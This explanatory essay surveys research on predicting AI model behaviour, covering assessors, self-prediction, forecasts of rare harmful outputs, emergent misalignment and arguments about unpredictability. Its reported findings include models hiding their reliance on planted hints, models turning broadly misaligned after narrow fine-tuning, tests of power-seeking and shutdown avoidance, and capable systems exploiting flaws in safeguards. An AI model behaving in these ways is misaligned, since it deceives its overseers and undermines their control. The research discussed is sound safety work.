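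The researchers used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on the scales, and checked that its ratings agreed with those of people. They could then rate models on the same scales. Microsoft's article *ADeLe* defines a model's ability on a scale as the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is below what the question requires.

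A question's difficulty can depend on things that have little to do with ability. Ten simple sums require no more mathematical skill than one, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake. A multiple-choice question is easier than an open one because a guess may be right. Zhou and colleagues included a scale for the amount of material in a question and added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess.

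For each of 15 language models, they trained an assessor on these 19 numbers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a small language model on the text of the questions to act as an assessor, and trained another assessor on averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words).

Each assessor has two scores, an AUROC and a calibration error. The AUROC is the probability that the assessor gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the actual success rate. If the model gets 76% of questions right in a group that the assessor rated at 80%, the gap is 0.04. The table gives both scores, with the calibration error in brackets, averaged over the 15 models with more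 weight on the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.81 (0.03) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.74 (0.05) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the demand scales separated successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned language model did. Training with the scales took four seconds on a laptop-class processor, compared with 300 hours on a GPU for the language model, though rating the questions takes extra computation. The scales' advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the assessor based on word vectors did slightly worse than guessing.

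The demand scales lost accuracy too, especially for reasoning models. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeeded even at the highest level of demand, which left few failures to learn from. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, so this problem has probably grown. The researchers suggest extending the scales upwards as models improve.

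The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). Microsoft's article says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure closely resembles the AUROC of 0.88 in the 2025 version, but an AUROC is not a percentage of correct forecasts, and this one applies to familiar tasks. Someone who predicted that GPT-4o would succeed on every question would have been right 71% of the time.

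### How people predict a model

Most people deciding whether to give a model a task have no assessor, so they ask it a few questions and generalise from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

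For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A fine-tuned version of BERT, an early language model, could predict from the text whether someone would revise, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a baseline that used only whether the first answer was correct. Wrong answers were more likely to change people's minds than right ones. A mistake on an easy question tended to lower expectations for a hard one, while success on the easy question made little difference.

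These habits would make sense for judging a person, but they often fail for language models. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another, it kept track of which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

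Such mistakes can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user gives the first model only arithmetic problems, and it gets them all right. She assumes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of problems from the three subjects, so it gets a third of them wrong.

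To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them on 500 random pairs of questions, with BERT standing in for human judgement. A model scored higher when this simulated judgement was confident about answers the model got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, and the weakest model scored 0.47. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might in medicine, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and a model with only 7 billion parameters came first with 0.392.

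The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the gap is tiny and the human judgements were simulated. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and participants saw only one answer before they judged. People who use a model every day may learn its peculiarities, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they gain experience. Still, the examples show why a few successful trials are not a good reason to trust a model with a different task, even one that seems easier.

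### Asking the model itself

A model might be able to predict its own behaviour better than any outsider can. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by asking models to predict a property of their answer to a hypothetical prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour short-term gains. They did not ask for the answer itself because a model could then have simply answered the prompt. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

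Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of questions. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. To test whether a model can predict itself better than another model can, the researchers also fine-tuned a different model on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy. Since each model was better at predicting itself, a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

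The training examples contained only each model's most likely behaviour, but the models also learned something about how likely the alternatives were. On one task, Llama's forecasts differed from the actual frequencies of its behaviour by 8.7 points on average, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 after training on another model's behaviour.

This kind of self-prediction has little practical use so far, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who wants to know the second character of an answer can just run the model. A forecast would be more valuable for a long answer, which takes more computation to produce, but the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about the length of a response, the name of the main character in a story, or whether a film review would be favourable. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working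 out the start of its answer and then extracting the property. If so, a single pass through the network would be enough for a word or two but not for a whole story.

The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for a property users might care about, which is whether a model would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

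Later research disagrees about what self-prediction shows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. The paper accepts that models predict themselves best, but attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned, not to explicit awareness of how they work. If resemblance explains the advantage, a closely related model could forecast a model's responses nearly as well as the model itself.

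In some experiments, an outside observer judged a model's state as accurately as the model itself did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models reflecting on their own state were no more accurate. Models asked for a factual sentence, for example, generally reported a low temperature, a guess anyone could have made from the request.

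Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input matched or beat the models. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, one model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. Singh and colleagues view Binder and colleagues' work more favourably, accepting that it shows access to information that outsiders lack. But they note that a model could get this information by simulating its own answer, without monitoring its internal states.

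A user could also forecast a model's behaviour by asking the model to explain it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this with other models as the predictors. A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from models of other families, even stronger ones. This advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which produce no hidden reasoning before they answer, though such reasoning might contribute to the advantage in models that do.

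A model's explanation can be useful and still omit the real cause of its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in prompts. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. A user who relied on that reasoning might forecast most answers correctly but still be wrong whenever a hint determined the answer.

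### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Assessors learn from failures, so they are little help with a failure that has never occurred. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every million requests on average. The chance that 10,000 tests will reveal it even once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

A failure that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about ten times in ten million uses. Passing all 10,000 tests shows, with 95% confidence, only that a model's failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses.

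*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a model comes to failing on each test request by estimating the probability $p$ of a harmful output. A single attempt would probably not distinguish a request that the model refuses in 999 of 1,000 attempts from one it refuses every time, although the first is riskier. The paper then examines how the highest $p$ among the requests grows as the number of requests increases.

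Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a risk score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, the highest scores in many kinds of data increase in proportion to the logarithm of the number of requests. They therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. This means that each tenfold increase in requests divides $-\ln p$ for the riskiest request by the same factor.

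In the hypothetical example below, that number is 2. The first two rows come from tests, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | $-\ln p$ for the riskiest | Probability of harm, $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would probably see no harmful answer. But by extrapolating the trend, she could forecast that 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

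Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several of Anthropic's models from 2024, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250.

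The forecasts were off by a factor of 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error in the probability itself was below 0.02, so many of the worst misses probably involved tiny risks. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference matters because a developer who underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model.

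Small risks add up across many requests, as they do across many answers to one prompt, so harm can be likely even if no single request looks dangerous. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 requests were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. Real harmful answers can take many forms, so estimating their total probability requires sampling many answers to each request. A smaller experiment did this, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly indicated whether the riskiest request would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time.

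The researchers also looked at harmful choices that no user had asked for. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as orders to act as a medical or sales assistant, and posed multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test sample had made the harmful choice the likelier one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model may also act differently in a real task than in a multiple-choice quiz.

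The method assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers break this assumption by deliberately adapting their requests to whatever works, and ordinary users break it when they find new uses for a model. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests. An increase from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is millionfold, and nobody has shown that the straight line continues that far. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual requests can tilt it considerably. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could reduce these problems by continuing to measure the highest risks after release and updating the forecast.

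### Surprises after further training

All of these forecasts assume that the model stays the same. Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular purpose, and this can also change its behaviour in unrelated ways. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of material makes a model act against its developers' intentions across a wide range of subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) credits the finding to Betley and colleagues, who produced the effect with material such as code containing security flaws.

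The same paper reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test fell less, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Tests of the original model would have found no misaligned answers to extrapolate from. The method of Jones and colleagues would not have helped, because it forecasts how an unchanged model behaves over more requests and does not cover changes to the model's weights. An assessor trained on the original model's results would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

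Even a surprising effect can be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found none that taught the task as well without also causing broad misalignment. The misalignment varied across questions, but the activations each question produced before fine-tuning could be used to predict the alignment scores afterwards. A developer who already knows that certain data cause misalignment may therefore be able to forecast where it will appear, but these results do not show how to identify such data in advance.

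One advantage of self-prediction is that a model's forecasts about itself can change along with its behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict itself, then fine-tuned it on answers from another model without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. These forecasts were far too inaccurate to replace testing, and they covered only simple properties. A developer who fine-tunes a model on financial data therefore still needs to test it afterwards, on a wide range of tasks beyond finance.

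## Does greater intelligence make a system harder to predict?

Tests of existing AI models would be a poor guide to future ones if systems became less predictable as they became more intelligent. Researchers have looked for this trend in the errors of language models. Some people also argue that predicting a mind far more capable than one's own is impossible in principle.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

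Suppose two models answer the same ten questions many times, and both get 30% of their answers wrong. The first gets the same three questions wrong every time. The second has a 30% chance of getting each question wrong on each attempt. After a few rounds, an observer could predict every result of the first model, but could predict only 70% of the second model's results, by always expecting a correct answer.

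To measure this difference, score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let $p$ be the share of attempts at a question that succeed. The average squared distance from a perfect score is $1-p$, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the spread of individual results around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all questions:

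$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}$$

The first model's three failed questions have $p = 0$, so they contribute bias but no variance, and the model's error-incoherence is 0. The second model has $p = 0.7$ on every question, which gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21. Its error-incoherence is $0.21/0.30$, or 0.7.

### Do more capable models fail less consistently?

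The measure comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by acting erratically, which would show up as variance.

The study tested three commercial reasoning models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice exams in science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. For most questions, the study collected at least 30 attempts. In the exams, the worked examples in the prompt also varied, so some of the variance came from the input.

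The clearest result was that, on every task, errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation for this second result. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. In either case, a forecaster could treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

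The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small networks, with at most 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks were better at heading for the lowest point, but their remaining errors were less consistent.

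Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the second model in the example, averaging ten attempts would reduce the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and leave the squared bias at 0.09, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.7 to about 0.19. But an agent usually can't average over several attempts when its actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

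*The Hot Mess of AI* also includes an earlier survey of 15 people by one of its co-authors, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four of them listed AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fitted the pursuit of a single, consistent set of goals. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

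The survey is weak evidence about predictability because it records the opinions of only a few people, and having many goals is different from being hard to predict. A large company, for example, may pursue several conflicting aims and still behave much the same from year to year.

### What error-incoherence leaves out

Another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, argues that the results mostly show errors becoming more consistent as models get larger. For example, Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence". A model that almost never fails could have a high error-incoherence if its few errors were inconsistent, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

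The researchers partly agreed. One reply under the same post concedes that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their own blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. A second reply defends the broader conclusion, arguing that if a powerful model sometimes pursues an unintended goal, it is safer for that goal to vary between runs than to stay the same. The reply also argues that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments, because scaling laws often extrapolate well. However, they extrapolate much better for average loss than for specific behaviour.

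*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more technical problem. For multiple-choice questions, *The Hot Mess of AI* mainly uses a version of error-incoherence based on log loss. When each attempt gives a single letter, this version treats the most common answer as the model's average answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is almost zero and nearly all the error counts as variance, however rare the mistakes are. The second model in the example would therefore score about 1, not 0.7.

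To illustrate the problem, Graham and colleagues invented four sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code:

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores as more incoherent than one whose answers are spread evenly over the options.

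The squared-error version has a similar tendency. For a single question, dividing the variance $p(1-p)$ by the error $1-p$ leaves $p$, the model's success rate. If the second model improved from 70% to 90% on every question, its variance would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, but its error-incoherence would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. Yet the model would be easier to predict, because an observer who always expected a correct answer would be right 90% of the time instead of 70%.

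Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including the entropy of a model's answers and how often two attempts disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. The same was true on the science questions. So larger models were more consistent overall in these tests, even where their error-incoherence rose.

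This criticism is less of a problem for the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on questions that took longer, which by itself would tend to lower error-incoherence, yet error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues set out to learn what a failure will look like if one occurs, and error-incoherence is still relevant to that question. But it can't show whether a model's behaviour as a whole is becoming harder to predict.

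### Consistency in newer models and agents

Graham and colleagues also tested consistency directly, using 175 questions on which a consistent respondent should have no good reason to contradict itself. They asked each model every question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Each model took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The test counts only clear contradictions, so it would miss subtler inconsistencies.

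Models fine-tuned on narrow data were much less consistent. When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times, but a version fine-tuned on insecure code claimed five incompatible identities. That version's score on school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%. However, a version fine-tuned on details matching Adolf Hitler's biography kept its mathematical ability but still contradicted itself more often than the original. Training can evidently make a model less consistent without changing how capable it is.

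Capable agents can still be unreliable on longer tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 that operates a computer. The agent completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only 36% on all ten. For the 42% that it completed on some attempts but not others, knowing that it could do the task was not enough to predict whether it would succeed next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. If intelligence itself made models erratic, one would expect reliability to have declined.

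An observer who knows how successful runs usually proceed might be able to predict some of these failures while the agent is still working. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks by models from 11 families. Successful runs tended to use tools in similar ways, while failing runs drifted from this pattern gradually rather than through a single early mistake. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that one cause of such drift may be the model losing track of instructions it received much earlier. Repeating the instructions just before an important decision would test this, but the post doesn't report such an experiment.

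### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has often used chess to distinguish predicting a player's moves from predicting the result of the game. A novice playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would be able to play equally well. But the novice can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win.

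The Elo rating system, which chess players use to compare their strength, expresses this confidence as a number. A player with a lead of $d$ rating points has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The expected score is 0.5 for equal players, about 0.91 with a lead of 400 points and 0.99 with a lead of 800. So as one player improves, her opponent finds her moves harder to foresee but the result easier to predict.

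Intelligent players sometimes also have a reason to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. An observer can't reliably guess the next move of a player who follows this strategy perfectly, but can predict that she will choose each option about a third of the time and break even in the long run. A comment under RobertM's post uses such games to object to treating all variation as error.

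Both examples depend on knowing what the player is trying to do. A grandmaster who secretly wanted to lose would be just as skilled, but the novice's prediction would be wrong. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, with the Go-playing program AlphaGo as their example. They define the "prediction problem" as predicting whether an AI system's actions will lead to acceptable outcomes. They argue that this problem is more fundamental than giving AI systems the right goals, because knowing that a system has the right goals already requires knowing what it will tend to do.

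They consider three ways an observer might know a system's goals. If a goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, using it to predict the system's behaviour is circular. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might learn to seek out the colour red, and start painting the floor when someone gives it paint. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they regard this as a fantasy for the kinds of AI that developers train.

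The charge of circularity seems too strong. People regularly infer a goal from past behaviour and use it to predict new behaviour. For example, they expect someone who has tried to win a thousand games of chess to try to win the next one. The inference can fail, but it isn't empty, because it applies to positions the player has never faced. It is weakest when two different goals produce the same behaviour until conditions change, as with the robot and the paint. Similarly, a person who has been honest with small sums for years as an employee may not be honest with a large one.

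### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that the prediction problem may have no solution. Their argument concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or a belief. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No intelligent system can know for certain, before it deliberates, what the result will be.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would act safely, the system could use it to know some of those results in advance.
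3. So there can be no such algorithm.

The first premise rests on the intuition that a system has to go through its reasons to find out where they lead. This intuition is compatible with determinism. Someone who knew enough about a man's brain might be able to predict whether he would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the man couldn't use this method to skip deliberating, because the calculation would take far more work than deciding.

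The second premise depends on three further claims. First, a safety-prediction algorithm would have to cover any deliberation that affects whether the system does harm. Second, a sufficiently intelligent system could run any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself. Third, the algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it predicts, since otherwise it might be intelligent too, and someone would have to predict its behaviour as well.

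Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they have no argument from first principles for the first premise, and it seems false for some properties of a decision. For example, a chess program might search millions of positions but be able to play only moves that pass a legality check. Before the search begins, we know the move will be legal, though not which move it will be. They could answer that a more general system might think of a way to disable the check. That is a serious worry, but it concerns how secure the check is rather than whether deliberation is predictable.

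A more rigorous argument supports something like the first premise. Suppose a man always sees a prediction of whether he will order tea or coffee, and then orders the other. No prediction he sees can be correct. However, a program of a few lines can do the same, so this obstacle has little to do with intelligence. It also disappears if the observer hides the prediction from him.

The second premise is also doubtful because an algorithm can be simple to describe but take a lot of computation to run. "Run an exact copy and see what it does" is a short instruction, but following it takes as much computation as running the original system, so the system couldn't use it to shorten its own deliberation. A prediction might also require the system's exact weights and random seed, which developers could try to withhold. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider designing AI systems that can't predict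 themselves, but object that nobody knows how to make a system generally intelligent and still incapable of such a simple task. Withholding information may be easier than limiting what a system can learn, although a very capable system might still obtain it.

The argument's most important limit, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, is that it applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, as when someone is fairly sure, without thinking about it in detail, that she won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, including predictions that a system is very likely to be safe. The modest results of experiments in which language models predict themselves don't rule out such predictions either.

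Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that when a mistake could be catastrophic, a probability is useful only if its margin of error is proven, and they know of no way to prove one for a generally intelligent system. Repeated tests give a margin of error for requests like those tested, but not for unfamiliar ones. This gap is real, but it exists for people too. A surgeon's record doesn't guarantee how she will act in an emergency unlike any she has faced. The higher stakes are a good reason to demand more evidence about an AI system, but they don't make it less predictable than a surgeon.

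### Does a controller need a copy of the system?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see another obstacle to probabilistic prediction in the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. They take the theorem to show that anything that controls a system exposed to random disturbances must have the same structure as that system. A controller for a highly intelligent AI would then have to be about as complex as the AI, and might be just as dangerous.

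This reading seems too strong. A thermostat can keep a room of more than $10^{27}$ molecules near 19°C by switching the heating on when the air is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns regulators that are both as successful and as simple as possible, and it requires only that the regulator's response depend on the state of the system. Many states can share one response, so the "model" inside a regulator can be very coarse, as long as it distinguishes the states that call for different actions.

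The theorem also concerns control, whereas prediction only requires an observer to anticipate an outcome. And people control one another without detailed models of each other's minds. A company that requires two signatures on every payment makes theft harder, even if its accountant doesn't know what the employees are thinking.

However, intelligence makes coarse control less secure. A candle under a thermostat will keep the heating off while the rest of the room freezes, but a room can't exploit that flaw deliberately. Employees can look for flaws in a safeguard, and may realise that two of them can steal together. A more intelligent system would probably find more such flaws. The past success of a simple safeguard may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work against a system that is trying to get around it.

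### The halting problem

Another argument for unpredictability comes from the theory of computation. The halting problem is to write a program that determines, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such program can exist. Suppose one did, and call it $H$. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that runs $H$ on $D$ itself, then runs forever if $H$'s output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs forever". $H$ would therefore give the wrong answer for $D$.

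Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the argument with an imagined AI that runs an arbitrary program and begins to harm people if the program ever stops. A test that could tell whether any possible AI is safe would have to be right about this one, so it would also solve the halting problem, which means no such test can exist.

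Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied the same year that this doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular system is safe. The proof relies on an AI whose harmful behaviour depends on an arbitrary program, and developers could avoid building one. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree and draw a comparison with calculators. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators by writing a specific program in a way that lets them check it.

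Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think the result puts a burden on developers. A language model with external memory can in principle carry out any computation, so a developer who wants a guarantee would have to show that the system's harmful behaviour doesn't depend on an undecidable computation. But being able to run any program isn't a sign of great intelligence. An old laptop can do it if someone keeps adding memory, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. No general test can therefore determine whether an arbitrary person following arbitrary instructions will ever do harm, but this hardly affects how well anyone can predict a particular colleague.

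The halting problem also applies only to programs that may run forever. If a language model can write at most 10,000 tokens and each token takes a fixed number of calculations, the run always ends, so running an exact copy shows what the model will write. If the length of the prompt is also limited, the number of possible prompts is finite, so one could in principle check them all.

Checking the system's behaviour on every possible input would take too long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. An agent that browses the web or talks to people is also harder to predict because its inputs depend on what the rest of the world does. Greater intelligence may make both problems worse, since people will give a more intelligent system longer tasks and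 more freedom to act. But a simple program that reads the same web pages would have just as many possible inputs.

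## Which similarities and differences between brains and artificial networks matter for prediction?

A system's structure affects how much an observer must know to predict it, regardless of how intelligent the system is. Brains and large artificial networks both spread information over many units and learn from experience, so nobody can predict either from its design alone. But a brain's responses also depend on ongoing activity, chemistry and memories that an observer usually can't see, whereas a language model answering a single question carries over no hidden state from earlier activity.

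### Shared representations and learning from experience

In both brains and artificial networks, many units usually take part in representing one thing, and each unit takes part in representing many things. This makes prediction harder for an observer who can record only a few units and easier for one who can record many. Suppose the sight of a dog raises the activity of each of 1,000 units by a tenth of the standard deviation of that unit's random variation. An observer of one unit could hardly tell that a dog had appeared. But if the units vary independently, their average activity rises by $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 3.2, of its own standard deviations, which makes the dog much easier to detect.

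Brains and artificial networks both learn, so their behaviour depends on their past. An engineer can predict what a calculator will do from its design, but the design of a learning system doesn't determine what it will learn. A record of what the system learned from would help with prediction. Developers can keep one for an artificial network, but nobody has a record of everything a person has experienced. Even a complete record doesn't fully determine what an artificial network learns, because training also depends on the random seed.

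### Loops, spikes and chemistry

In the brain, signals constantly travel in loops between neighbouring cells and between regions. This recurrence makes prediction harder because the response to a picture depends partly on activity already circulating. In a transformer, signals pass through the layers in one direction for each token, and the weights and the text so far determine everything that carries over to the next step.

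Loops can also make behaviour more dependable. De Lange, Schmitt and Heilbron (2022), in *Reconstructing the predictive architecture of the mind and brain*, cite evidence that networks without feedback match primate brains and behaviour well on simple images. Recurrent networks become essential when objects are partly hidden, cluttered or blurred. A researcher who tested a feedback-free model only on clear pictures would probably overestimate how well it predicts what a driver sees in fog.

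A small disturbance changes whether a neuron spikes only if the neuron is near its threshold, just as it changes which token greedy decoding picks only if the top candidates are nearly tied. But a language model gives the same answer on a slow computer as on a fast one if the arithmetic is the same, while a neuron may respond only if its inputs arrive within milliseconds of one another. To predict a neuron's exact response, an observer therefore has to measure when each input arrives.

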